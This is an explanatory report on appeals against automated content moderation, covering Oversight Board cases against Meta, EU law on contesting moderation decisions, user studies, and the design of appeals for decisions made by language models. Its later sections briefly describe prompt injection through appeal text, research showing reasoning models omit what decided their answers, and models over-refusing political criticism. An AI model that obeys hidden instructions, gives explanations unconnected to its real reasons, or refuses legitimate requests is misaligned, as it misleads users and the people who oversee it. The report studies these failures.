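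A user can also lose an appeal over a mistake that the company later corrects for many accounts at once. On July 5, 2026, OpenAI suspended a large number of accounts, and it later reported the problem as resolved. A reply to one user in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support* acknowledges how frustrating the suspension was, "especially if your appeal was processed before the broader fix was rolled out". Someone in that position could have lost an appeal against a wrongful suspension and then got the account back anyway. A table of appeals would still list the suspension as a correct decision.

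## Oversight Board cases on automated enforcement

The Oversight Board publishes detailed accounts of individual cases, several of which trace an error from the first automated flag to the failed appeal. These accounts can show what went wrong, whereas appeal counts show only how many decisions a platform reversed.

### What the Board can make Meta do

A Facebook or Instagram user who has lost an appeal to Meta can ask the Oversight Board to review the decision. Meta can also refer cases, and the Board chooses which cases to take. Meta funds the Board (Constantin, 2026, *AI models may be stifling political speech, a study warns*).

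The Oversight Board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions* lists three kinds of ruling. Standard decisions are in-depth reviews with recommendations, and expedited decisions deal with urgent situations. Summary decisions cover cases in which Meta reverses its decision after the Board has selected the post.

All three decisions bind Meta, but only on the post in question. Meta must also assess whether it can treat identical posts in a similar context the same way. It has to respond to the Board's recommendations but doesn't have to follow them, so a user who wins can get the post back without Meta fixing the cause of the error.

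### Breast cancer photos removed as nudity

In October 2020, an Instagram user in Brazil posted an image for breast cancer awareness month. It contained eight photographs of symptoms, five of them with uncovered nipples. A classifier trained to find nudity in photos removed it. Meta, then called Facebook, banned uncovered female nipples in its Community Standards but made an exception for breast cancer awareness.

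The Oversight Board's *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity* decision found that Facebook's classifier had failed to recognise the words "Breast Cancer", which appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image. The user appealed, but the Board could not establish that a person had looked at the appeal. Facebook restored the post in December, after the Board had selected the case and more than a month after the breast cancer awareness campaign it supported had ended. Facebook then argued that the Board had nothing left to decide, but the Board disagreed and overturned the removal in January 2021.

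The notice to the user added to the confusion because it cited Instagram's shorter Community Guidelines, which made exceptions for mastectomy scars and breastfeeding but didn't mention cancer awareness. Under those guidelines, the removal looked correct. A language model would probably have read the Portuguese words, but it might still have removed the post if its prompt contained the shorter guidelines.

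The Board recommended that Facebook improve its detection of text in images, tell users when automation had acted on their posts, and let people appeal automated nudity removals to a human. It also asked for regular audits of a representative sample of automated removals, and for figures on how many automated removals human reviewers reversed. In February 2021, Meta committed to acting on three of the recommendations and said it was assessing three others. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* describes the technical changes, which included more training data and more human review where the software's predictions were less certain.

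The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) reports that, over 30 days in early 2023, those changes helped send human reviewers 2,500 posts that Meta's systems would previously have removed. The paper doesn't give the number that the reviewers then allowed, so this step prevented at most 2,500 wrongful removals in that period.

Similar errors still occurred. The Oversight Board's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) concerns an educational video that Meta removed nine years after a user posted it. *Educational posts about ovulation* (2024) notes that Meta had by then also deployed a new classifier for health content. In another decision, the Board observed that Meta said it had carried out the recommendation on audits but had not published information to demonstrate this.

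### One cartoon and 215 appeals

Some automated removals involve no new judgment. Meta's Media Matching Service banks store images and videos that reviewers have already judged. Software converts each one into a string of data called a hash, then looks for matching copies and treats them all the same way.

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon as a comment. It imitated the national police crest and showed three officers beating a person on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later, when only three people had viewed it. A reviewer had mistakenly added the cartoon to a bank of images for criminal organisations, which Meta used to enforce its rule against praising or supporting dangerous groups.

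Meta told the Board that two reviewers had to agree before an image entered this kind of bank. This protects well against a slip by one person, but less well against an image that two people are likely to misread in the same way.

The user appealed, and Meta upheld the removal under a different rule, the one against inciting violence. Meta later accepted that the cartoon had broken neither rule. The user had therefore lost on a different accusation from the one they appealed against. DeepSeek similarly gave a new reason for calling the same conduct unsafe when Weng and colleagues reworded its policy.

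Across the platform, 215 people appealed against removals of the cartoon, and 210 of them won. The successful appeals triggered an alert to Meta's engineers at about the time Meta removed the user's comment. But when the Board raised the case a month later, the cartoon was still in the bank, where it could match other copies. Meta then reversed the remaining removals, along with the strikes and account restrictions that had come with them.

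The Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022) overturned Meta's removal of the cartoon. It recommended that Meta re-examine images stored in its banks when their removals are often appealed and often reversed, set a time limit for taking mistaken entries out of a bank, and publish the banks' error rates for each policy. Meta did not let the Board publish how many times the company had removed the cartoon, arguing that the number didn't accurately reflect the quality of its matching systems.

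In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, Meta agreed to implement the first recommendation in part and to work towards time limits for each bank. It said that for some established banks it already identified images with a high appeal rate within 48 hours. It declined to publish the error rates, saying that figures for one component would give an incomplete picture of the whole system.

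Meta also expected more of its teams to adopt an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement against an image after a small number of successful appeals if the ratio of successful to unsuccessful appeals is high enough. Meta did not give the thresholds. If they were ten successful appeals and a success rate above 50%, the breaker would have paused removals of the cartoon after ten or eleven decided appeals.

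A matching bank is very stable because it always gives the same image the same verdict, but in this case the verdict was wrong every time. A language model that judged each copy separately might have passed some of them. *Case as Judge* proposes deciding new posts by the labels on similar stored cases. This method would be vulnerable to the same problem, because a mislabelled case could keep influencing new decisions until someone corrected it.

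### Appeals without a human reviewer

After the Hamas attack of October 7, 2023, Meta lowered the confidence thresholds at which its classifiers removed posts from Israel and Gaza under several policies, including those on graphic content and hate speech. The written rules stayed the same. The lower thresholds made Meta less likely to miss violations, but they also led it to remove many posts that broke no rule.

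One of the removed posts, in the Board's Al-Shifa Hospital case, contained footage of a strike during Israeli military operations in Gaza. The 2024 paper reports that Meta removed the post and rejected the user's appeal automatically, based on a classifier score. No person reviewed it at either stage. The Board overturned the removal.

People who want a post taken down can also fail to get a human review. In November 2025, a Facebook user posted a video, apparently made with AI, in which a Scottish councillor seemed to excuse rapes by refugees. The councillor and another person reported it. According to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views* (September 2026), Meta's systems didn't prioritise the post for human review, and no person reviewed it when they both appealed.

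Human review might not have helped them, though. When the Board raised the case, Meta looked at the video again and concluded it was allowed. A majority of the Board ruled that it was hate speech against refugees as a group, while a minority thought its target was the councillor's supposed views.

### Reviewers who saw one image out of eight

A human reviewer can also make a wrong decision because of what the software shows them. An Instagram user in Argentina posted a political poem as a carousel, a single post made up of eight images. The second image contained two slurs, for gay men and trans women. According to the Oversight Board's *Reclaimed Slurs Removal Shows Errors in Instagram Carousel Moderation*, Meta's automated systems sent that image to a moderator, who could not see the other seven.

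In *Poem About Political Protest in Argentina*, a moderator removed an image from a carousel for hateful conduct, and Meta gave the user a strike. A second reviewer rejected the appeal. The Oversight Board overturned the decision and recommended that moderators see the whole carousel before they decide. In another carousel case, the Board reported Meta's admission that the image it had removed contained no slur. The slur was in other images of the same post.

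The Oversight Board's *Eating Disorder Awareness Posts* (2025) describes an enforcement failure involving carousels that two Instagram users in the United States posted during Eating Disorders Awareness Week. One told a personal story of recovery, and the other gave advice on how to talk to people who look underweight. Meta's rule bans promoting eating disorders but lets people share their experiences and raise awareness. Automated systems flagged both posts in early 2025, the first more than two years after it went up, and human reviewers decided both broke the rule.

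The second author, who identifies as a mental health professional, received a severe strike and could not go live or post ads for 30 days. The reviewer had seen only the third image, which gave examples of hurtful remarks and better alternatives.

Both users appealed, and in each case a reviewer found that the post broke no rule. Meta then sent the posts to more reviewers, but the images failed to load in their review tool. Without a second verdict, Meta left the removals in place. It restored the posts and cancelled the strike only after the Board selected the cases.

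That appeal went wrong because the rule for incomplete reviews favoured the original decision. Better judgment would not have helped, since the person who managed to review each post got it right. Appeals decided by a language model would also need a rule for images that don't load.

The Board overturned both removals and recommended that Meta disclose how it prevents wrongful removals during awareness weeks. These weeks are predictable, and in a sample of more than 18,000 posts, the Board found a consistent rise in posts about eating disorders during them. It couldn't investigate the errors much further because Meta answered none of its 14 questions.

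### Exceptions, slurs and translation

Many of these rules contain an exception that somebody failed to apply. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) covers five more examples from Facebook and Instagram. Meta allows slurs that people use about themselves or in an empowering way, if the intent is clear. But it removed a Hindi video about Udaiya Chamar, a 19th-century revolutionary whose name includes a word that people have used as a caste insult. It also removed a comment from Ecuador in which someone affectionately called a friend "my cholo", a word that can be an insult to Indigenous and mixed-race people.

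Meta restored all five posts after the Board raised them. Only one was in English. The Board doesn't describe how Meta detected the posts, so the cases are evidence about how exceptions are applied but may not be evidence about automation. A language model might do better with the revolutionary's name, because the caption made the reference clear. The Ecuadorian comment is harder, because the word can be friendly or insulting depending on who says it to whom.

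Other cases concern translation, either of users' words or of Meta's rules. Meta removed a comment on Kenyan politics for containing "tugeges", a word on its slur list that it translates as "retarded Kikuyu". Meta's *Comment on Kenyan Politics Using a Designated Slur* (2025) records that the Oversight Board overturned the removal that December. In an earlier decision, the Board asked Meta to translate its internal guidance into Modern Standard Arabic so that moderators could better judge when an exception for slurs applied. It noted that Meta had taken no further action on a recommendation from a previous case, about Myanmar, to provide the guidance in the languages that moderators work in.

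An exception can also be lost from the instructions. Robertson reported in The Verge in 2021 that Instagram had removed a post criticising the solitary confinement of Abdullah Öcalan, a founder of the militant Kurdistan Workers' Party, because Facebook had misplaced the policy that allowed it. With policy-as-prompt, someone could at least check whether the prompt included the exception.

### A banned account

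In June 2026, the Board ruled for the first time on a permanent account ban. Its ordinary powers cover only individual posts, so users can't appeal account bans to it. Meta referred this case as a pilot. The Instagram account had more than 70,000 followers, and two of its posts showed a bullseye over a female journalist's face.

Meta's strike system bans an account when its violations reach a set threshold, and staff can also ban an account for a single violation if it is serious enough. This account was close to the threshold but hadn't reached it. Meta had restricted it ten times, including seven times for 30 days, but on Instagram a restriction only stops the user from broadcasting live.

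Meta didn't promptly review either threat. The journalist complained to employees she knew, and staff first removed only a post that insulted her. After a second complaint they found the threats and banned the account.

In *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures*, the Oversight Board upheld the ban because of the account holder's threats, but criticised almost everything else about Meta's handling of the case. It found that a target without contacts at Meta would have had no recourse, and that the account holder might have had more chances to change course if Meta had acted on the violations sooner. Meta's published rules also contradicted each other, since one page mentioned a 30-day restriction on posting after five strikes and another said that this penalty began at ten. A user with seven strikes would be restricted under only the first page, and a language model given both pages would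 have no sound way to choose between them.

The Board's strongest remarks about appeals drew on more than 750 public comments, many from people who had lost accounts. Some complained that Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. Others said Meta had wrongly accused them of posting child sexual exploitation material. The Board treats these complaints as anecdotal, and the banned users who write to it are not a random sample.

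The Oversight Board wrote that an appeal isn't effective if it runs the decision through the same automated process, "expecting different results with the same inputs". The Board wants users to be able to give written reasons and say that an exception applies, such as satire or news reporting. It accepts AI in the review of appeals but wants human review prioritised for borderline cases, especially where one violation is enough for a ban.

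Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles for the whole industry instead of formal recommendations. In a statement quoted in MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process*, Meta welcomed the decision and promised a further update after a review.

### Classifiers, matching banks and language models

None of the main cases identifies a language model as the cause of the error.

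| Case | Automated step | Technology | Appeal to Meta | Board's ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer photos | Removed the post | Image classifier | Failed, human review uncertain | Overturned |
| Colombian cartoon | Removed the comment | Matching bank | Failed under a different rule | Overturned |
| Al-Shifa footage | Removed the post and rejected the appeal | Classifier | Failed without human review | Overturned |
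| Argentine poem | Sent one image to a moderator | Not specified | Failed before a second reviewer | Overturned |
| Eating disorder posts | Sent the posts to reviewers | Not specified | Failed although a reviewer found no violation | Overturned |
| Banned account | Counted strikes | Strike system | None described | Upheld |

Meta may have used a language model to flag some of the posts in 2025, but the Board's decisions refer only to "automated systems". In those cases, people then decided to remove the posts.

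A more accurate classifier or reviewer might have avoided the error over the breast cancer photos, but it would not have taken the cartoon out of the bank, shown the moderator the rest of the poem or made the images load. If Meta replaces its classifiers and reviewers with a language model but keeps the same queues, strike counts and review tools, some of these failures will probably remain.

### The Board's work on language models

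In a 2024 paper, the Board draws lessons from its earlier cases. It thinks generative AI may be better at interpreting posts and explaining decisions, but says new systems must be shown to work where older ones did poorly. It warns companies not to rely on English-language tests, or on pooled results in which English dominates, and asks them to give outside researchers access to data.

The paper also contains some of the best figures on what people want to say when they appeal. On the Board's recommendation, Meta let users indicate why a removed post might fall under an exception. In February 2024, Meta received more than seven million appeals against removals for hate speech, and eight in ten people who appealed used the new option. Of those, one in three said the post was a joke, and one in five said it was meant to raise awareness. If each appeal is counted as one person, roughly 1.9 million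 people said that month that their post was a joke.

The paper gives no figures on how many of those appeals succeeded. Someone who had posted real abuse could also select "it was a joke", so the option helps only if it leads the reviewer to check the context. The Board had also asked Meta to prioritise such appeals for human review. In its report on the first half of 2025, Meta was still assessing whether it could.

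When Meta announced its move to advanced AI in March 2026, the Board's four co-chairs cautiously welcomed it. *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) says the plan could reduce wrongful removals, improve explanations and spare reviewers from seeing the worst material. It also warns that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and that fast-moving crises could outpace the safeguards. It calls for independent oversight, regular audits based on actual performance, and publication of Meta's test results across cultures and conflict zones.

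In July 2026, the Board published an experiment on language models. EconoTimes' *Meta Oversight Board Finds Higher AI Refusals Under Speech Restrictions* reports that the Board tested ten commercial models from six providers with requests for political criticism. The models refused 34% of requests about places that restrict speech and 14% of those about places that protect it better. The Board called this "censorship by proxy", according to MLex's *AI systems reinforce political censorship, Meta’s Oversight Board says* (2026).

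Like the refusals Dai and colleagues tracked, these percentages can't be read as rates of wrongful removal. But the experiment gives Meta a reason to test whether its moderation model treats criticism of different governments alike, especially after the Colombian cartoon case.

The most relevant project began on October 1, 2026. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation*, the Board announced research into how companies should use language models to enforce their rules. The research will draw on early, confidential access to the deployment of Meta's model-based system. The Board asked the public for evidence on how such systems compare with classifiers and human reviewers, when they should pass a case to a person, how to audit them and how appeals should work. As of early December 2026, the Board does not appear to have published its report.

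The access could reveal information that outsiders can't get, such as how often Meta's model and its reviewers disagree. Confidentiality may limit how much of it becomes public, as it did when Meta withheld the number of cartoon removals.

### Why the cases can't give an error rate

Users can go to the Board only after losing their appeal to Meta, so the Board's cases can make Meta's appeals process look less reliable than it is. Meta's reviewers correctly granted 210 of the 215 appeals over the cartoon, about 98%, and those 210 users had no reason to go further. The user whose case the Board heard was presumably one of the other five.

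The share of rulings against Meta is also a poor measure of its error rate. In a summary decision, Meta has already admitted its mistake, so the outcome is settled before the Board rules. The Board also picks cases for the issues they raise. Five wrongly removed posts with slurs prove that Meta sometimes misapplies its exception, but not how often it does so.

The same selection would distort a test that scored language models by how often they agreed with the Board's rulings. A program that always reversed Meta's decision would do well, and the published rulings may be in newer models' training data. The Board also split over the fake video of the councillor, so a model could disagree with the official ruling and still agree with some of the Board's members.

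Individual cases are better evidence of how an error arises and spreads than of how often it happens. The cartoon case shows that 210 appeals can succeed without correcting the source of the mistake, and the eating disorder posts show that a user can lose even after a reviewer has agreed with them. To measure how often this happens, Meta would need to audit a representative sample of its automated removals and publish the results, as the Board recommended in its breast cancer decision.

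## Legal rights to appeal and studies of people who use them

The Oversight Board chooses its cases and covers only Meta's services. European Union law gives users of most large platforms a right to contest a moderation decision, and it bars platforms from deciding the appeal with software alone. Studies of users suggest that such rights can correct mistakes without making people feel fairly treated.

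### What the Digital Services Act requires

The Council of the EU and the European Parliament adopted the Digital Services Act in 2022. The duties it places on a service depend on what the service does with its users' content.

| Duty | Services covered | What the user gets |
|---|---|---|
| Clear terms (Article 14) | All intermediary services, from internet access to search engines | Rules in plain language, with information about algorithmic decisions and human review |
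| Statement of reasons (Article 17) | Hosting services, which store information at a user's request | An explanation of a removal, demotion, loss of payment or suspension |
| Internal complaints (Article 20) | Online platforms, which also spread that information to the public | A free appeal, open for at least six months |
| Out-of-court disputes (Article 21) | Online platforms | A decision by an independent body, which doesn't bind either side |

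Articles 20 and 21 exempt small firms (fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million), but Article 17 does not. A small forum that pastes a ready-made policy into gpt-oss-safeguard therefore has to explain its removals but doesn't have to hear appeals.

If a large platform in the EU removed the post about Dana's sourdough, it would have to tell the author what it had done, which facts it relied on, which clause of the harassment rule the post broke and why, and how to contest the decision. It would also have to say whether it used automation to find the post or to decide on it. A platform doesn't have to give this explanation if it has no contact details for the author or if the post is deceptive bulk advertising.

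The author still wouldn't learn everything that might have affected the verdict. Article 17 doesn't require the platform to name the model or reveal the prompt, although changing either can change the verdict. Article 14 requires platforms to announce significant changes to their terms, but a platform could easily decide that rewording a prompt doesn't change its terms.

The author has six months to complain, starting on the day they are informed of the decision. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform leaves it up. The platform must reverse its decision if the complaint gives sufficient grounds to think the post broke no rule, or contains information showing that the person's conduct didn't warrant the penalty. A complaint can therefore succeed because of new facts, such as the years that Dana and her friend have baked together.

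But under Article 20, the user has to show that the post is compatible with the terms as a whole. A platform could therefore drop its original accusation and uphold the removal under a different rule, as Meta did with the Colombian cartoon, though it would have to give reasons for the new decision.

Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on complaints, and platforms may not make those decisions "solely on the basis of automated means". The rule applies to the decisions and not to the system, so it is better read as requiring a person to take part in each decision. A company might still argue that it is enough for staff to oversee an automated system and check a sample of its decisions. Even under the stricter reading, the Act sets no minimum for what the person must do, so a reviewer who approves a model's recommendation after ten seconds has arguably taken part. The Act has no equivalent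 rule for the original removal, which can be fully automatic.

Users can take a dispute to any certified body, and the wording of Article 21 doesn't require them to complain to the platform first. National regulators certify bodies that have relevant expertise and are independent of platforms and users. The platform has to engage in good faith, but it can refuse if someone has already resolved a dispute about the same content on the same grounds. The body's decision isn't binding, so the platform can decline to restore a post even if the user wins. Users can also go to court at any stage.

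### Whether AI assistants are covered

The Act's definitions don't mention AI assistants, so whether it applies depends on what an assistant does. One that saves conversations probably counts as a hosting service for the messages users type, though perhaps not for the model's replies, which come from the company. If so, a company that suspends someone over those messages must give them a statement of reasons.

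The right to complain is harder to apply because Articles 20 and 21 cover only online platforms. To count as one, a service must make users' information available to a potentially unlimited number of people, and a private conversation with an assistant isn't visible to anyone else. Public links to chats come closer to meeting this test, but the Act doesn't count public sharing that is only a minor and ancillary feature of another service. An assistant that searches the web might qualify as a search engine, but the two articles don't cover search engines.

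On this reading, someone banned from a private assistant has a right under the Act to an explanation but not to a free appeal with human involvement, although Anthropic does hear appeals. The right to an explanation is also limited. Article 17 applies when a company objects to information that the user provided, so it may not cover a ban for opening an account from an unsupported location, which is one of Anthropic's grounds.

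### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers both AI assistants and social networks. Its Article 22 concerns decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. According to AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, the law generally bans such decisions but allows exceptions, for example if a contract makes them necessary or the person explicitly consents. In those two cases, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

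Losing an account that one needs for work could well be significant enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply, but having a single joke removed probably isn't. Article 22 may therefore be most helpful with bans from AI assistants, which is the area where the Digital Services Act provides the least help.

On November 19, 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the article, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. National governments also resisted the change, and EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reports that their first compromise draft left it out.

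A later draft restored a small part of it. The Council of the EU's April note *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026) describes a text that keeps the prohibition but clarifies the exception for contracts. Under this draft, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. A banned user could then no longer argue on that ground alone that automation was unnecessary.

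As of early December 2026, none of this is law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that governments had agreed their negotiating position on October 21. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* notes that talks can begin only once Parliament has its own position. In mid-November, Turki's *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (2026) still described the changes as a proposal. It also reports that Uber drivers have defended their rights at work by using the GDPR to request the data that the company held about them. A banned user could try making the same kind of request.

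### The United States

American users have no general federal right to an explanation or an appeal. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 shields a service from liability for removing, in good faith, material it considers objectionable. The First Amendment protects speech only from the government. Disputes with a company therefore usually depend on its own terms, which tend to give it wide discretion.

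For most removals, an American can appeal to Meta only because Meta chooses to offer appeals. Copyright law is a partial exception because it lets people contest some removals. Another is a 2021 Texas law that requires the largest platforms to explain removals and hear appeals. Industry groups challenged it, and in 2024 the Supreme Court sent the case back to the lower courts.

### Appeals and perceived fairness

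*At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) reports a large online experiment that compared several forms of appeal with having no appeal. None of the appeal designs made people see the automated moderation decisions as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or feel that they had more control.

The appeals that participants wrote suggest why. People contested the decision itself, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, none of which an appeal about one post can settle.

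Appeals may still be useful despite this result, because the experiment measured perceptions and not whether appeals corrected mistakes. Platforms reverse many decisions on appeal, and getting a post back helps even a person who still thinks the platform is unfair.

Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) showed American Facebook users moderation decisions and randomly described each one as the work of paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts or a jury of users. Participants considered expert panels more legitimate than algorithms or juries, but whether they agreed with the decision mattered more than who had supposedly made it.

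Satisfaction is therefore a poor measure of whether an appeals process is accurate. If people mainly judge a process by its result, a platform could satisfy everyone who appeals by granting every appeal, including those from people who did harass someone. A platform that correctly rejected most appeals would get low ratings. Both experiments predate the use of large language models for enforcement, and people may now feel differently about automated decisions.

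Vaccaro, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Contestability For Content Moderation*, asked users what they wanted instead. They held nine two-hour workshops with 33 people from three groups that moderation had harmed, who were people of colour, LGBTQ+ people and artists. About two thirds had experienced moderation themselves or heard about it from a friend. The participants' designs called for more representation of groups like theirs in decisions, better communication and more compassion. These designs can suggest what to build, but the sample was small and deliberately chosen, so the study can't show how many users would want it.

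The same paper describes the case of Lance Brown Eyes, whose account Facebook suspended under its real-name rule. Facebook's software was also suspending other Native Americans with names such as Lone Hill. Many of them appealed, and Brown Eyes got his name back, but Facebook did not change the automated system until the community went to the press. Individual appeals also left the automated system unchanged in the Colombian cartoon case.

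People who have lost accounts describe similar frustrations. Are's *'Dysfunctional' appeals and failures of algorithmic justice in Instagram and TikTok* studied activists, sex workers, sex educators and LGBTQ+ users who had tried to recover content or accounts through automated appeals. It found worrying loopholes in both platforms' procedures. Because the study is about people with bad experiences, it can identify faults but can't measure how common they are.

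### Explanations and later behaviour

Explanations might also help people follow the rules next time. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019). People who received an explanation for a removal were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for platforms that want software to write them.

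The study is observational, so the explanations may not have caused the whole difference. Moderators may explain removals mainly to people who seem willing to learn. Fewer removals also aren't always a good sign, because people may stop posting things that the rules allow. Vaccaro and colleagues mention artists who learned to censor their own work to keep their accounts, even though some platforms permit nudity in art. If a wrong explanation taught Dana's friend to stop joking, it would count as a success in this kind of study.

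### An experiment with AI help for people who report posts

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), the newest experiment, studied people who report illegal content under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act. These reports must explain why the content is illegal, which is difficult for anyone without legal training. The experiment measured correct answers as well as perceptions.

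The 450 participants lived in Germany and used an imitation of Facebook's reporting form. Each saw ten harmless posts and two illegal ones, and had to choose the provision of German law that each illegal post broke. One group of 150 had no help. A second group saw one suggested provision, already highlighted, with a short reason. The third group saw arguments for and against several provisions, with none highlighted.

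For the two groups with help, the AI's advice was right about one of the illegal posts and deliberately wrong about the other.

| | One suggestion with a reason | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Correct provision when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Correct provision when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

People who saw both sides were far more likely to choose the right provision when the AI was wrong. When it was right, they took about half a minute longer and did slightly worse, although that difference in accuracy may be chance. If the figures are taken at face value, showing both sides lowers accuracy by 4.7 points when the AI is right and raises it by 28 points when the AI is wrong, so it improves accuracy overall if the AI is wrong more than about 14% of the time (4.7 / 32.7).

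The most harmful errors were plausible ones, such as suggesting the law against incitement to crime for a post that broke the law against hate speech. People more easily noticed suggestions unrelated to the post. If better models make fewer absurd mistakes, the remaining ones may be harder to catch.

Choosing the right provision didn't help participants justify their choice. Two trained raters scored the written reasons for coverage of the legal elements, depth, treatment of proportionality and overall quality. The three groups, two with different kinds of AI help and one with none, didn't reliably differ on any of these.

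Seeing both sides also didn't make people more lenient. When the AI suggested a provision that was too broad, 92% of those who saw both sides chose a severe action such as removal, compared with 82% of those who saw one suggestion, though that difference could also be due to chance.

The better design both added opposing arguments and removed the highlighted answer, so the experiment can't show which change helped. Sekwenz and colleagues also excluded participants who reported harmless posts, so the results provide little evidence about wrongful reports.

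The results may not apply directly to appeals, because the participants were members of the public, not trained reviewers. But a reviewer who opens an appeal and sees the model's verdict with a confident reason is in much the same position as the group with one suggestion. If trained reviewers respond similarly, they will catch fewer of the model's mistakes than people might expect from Article 20's requirement for human involvement.

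### When the stated reason isn't the real one

Article 17 requires a platform to give the facts and circumstances it relied on. A language model can easily write a statement that looks right, but the reason it gives may have little to do with what produced the verdict. Sekwenz and colleagues cite research that already uses models to generate these statements.

If a platform notifies a user that it removed a post for naming a private person, the same post without the name should normally get a different verdict. If it doesn't, the name either wasn't the reason or wasn't the only one.

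The problem is clearest with a model like CoPE, which outputs only a 0 or a 1. A platform that used it would need someone or something else to write the explanation, and an explanation from a second model would only be a guess at why CoPE flagged the post. A model that gives its verdict and reason together isn't necessarily more reliable, as DeepSeek's shifting reasons in the copyright case suggest.

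*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), by Anthropic researchers, provides more direct evidence. The researchers added hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. These models are now old and the questions weren't about moderation, but the experiment shows that detailed reasoning can omit what decided the answer.

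People also find reasons for decisions they have already made, and a reason can be useful even if it was found after the decision. If the reason given in the notice is that the post threatened a stranger, Dana's friend can show that Dana isn't a stranger. This only helps if the reason is specific and open to challenge, and if the platform changes its decision when the reason turns out to be wrong. A model that can always find another clause to support the decision undermines this, and Article 20 allows the platform to switch to that clause.

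A convincing reason could also stop people from appealing. None of these studies measured that, but more than half of the participants who saw a wrong suggestion with a reason failed to choose the right provision. If users similarly accept wrong explanations of why their content was removed, platforms will receive fewer valid appeals, and their reversal counts will fall even though the original decisions have not improved.

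## Designing an appeals process for decisions made by language models

If a platform wrongly removes the joke about Dana's sourdough, her friend needs an appeals process that can find and correct the mistake. Few studies examine how to build one for decisions made by language models. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (Gabani, 2026) reviewed 49 works on fraud detection, moderation and related tasks, and found research on appeals and procedural justice particularly underdeveloped. Designers therefore have to start from failures seen elsewhere and from calculations with assumed numbers.

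### The notice and the saved record

The notice should name the clause the model applied, quote the words that broke it and list the clause's exceptions. Instagram's notice about the breast cancer photos left out the relevant exception. Dana's friend may not think to argue that the post was a joke between friends unless the notice lists an exception for such jokes.

The platform should then have to defend the removal under that clause. If it wants to rely on another rule, as Meta did with the Colombian cartoon, it should treat that as a new decision, with its own notice and appeal.

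For each verdict, the platform should save the exact policy text and prompt, the model's version and settings, the post as the model received it, the raw answer, and what the software did with that answer. Rewording a policy flips some verdicts, and providers update models without announcing it. Without these details, an investigator may be unable to explain a mistake.

Palla and colleagues propose a "prompt genealogy", a history of every change to a prompt's wording, structure and format, with the reason for each, similar to the version control that programmers use. They worry about the overhead of documenting every small edit, but most of the work can be automated. Software can save a new version after every edit, even a changed comma, and each verdict then needs to record only the version number. Staff would still have to write the reasons, so a platform could require them only for edits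 that change verdicts on a fixed set of test posts.

A good record also makes it easier to assign responsibility. Palla and colleagues point out that a bad outcome can come from the policy's wording, the model's interpretation, or both. An investigator can rerun the saved case several times with the policy reworded to mean the same thing, then several times with another model, and see which change reverses the verdict.

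*It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (Neumann, Turk and colleagues, 2026) describes a "prompt stack" in which the model developer's instructions take priority over those of the company using the model. A platform that rents a model may never see the developer's instructions, so it should at least insist on a fixed, dated version of the model.

Neumann and colleagues also note that some moderators may want to keep their prompts secret, because people who know the wording can get around them more easily. A platform could tell users which clause was applied and why, and reserve the full record for appeal reviewers and outside bodies.

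### Room for new facts

Dana's friend then needs a way to explain the friendship. A form can list the rule's exceptions as choices, with space for an explanation and links to earlier posts. The reviewer needs to see all of this and the whole post. If an image doesn't load, the case should stay open. Meta's process instead left the eating disorder posts down, even though a reviewer had found no violation.

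Some explanations will be false, because an abuser can also claim to be a friend. Asking Dana would often show whether the explanation is true, although a real victim might feel pressured to call the post a joke.

If a model reads the explanation, users can also try to manipulate the model, for example by hiding instructions in the text (prompt injection). *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which apologetic wording led models to rate chatbot answers as safer than they were. If appeals work the same way, a polite abuser would have an advantage over an innocent person who is angry.

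### Running the same model again

Suppose 1,000 people appeal the removal of their posts, and 400 of those posts broke no rule. The platform runs the same model again with the same prompt, and 3% of the verdicts change at random. The rerun restores 12 of the 400 posts that broke no rule and 18 of the 600 that broke one.

The platform started with 400 wrong outcomes and now has 406, made up of 388 uncorrected removals and 18 wrongful restorations. Of the 30 people who win their appeals, 40% deserved to, the same share as among everyone who appealed, so the process does no better than picking winners at random.

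Real jitter may be less random than this, because borderline cases probably change more often and the model may be wrong about more of them. But even if all 30 changes corrected mistakes, 370 of the 400 wrong removals would remain.

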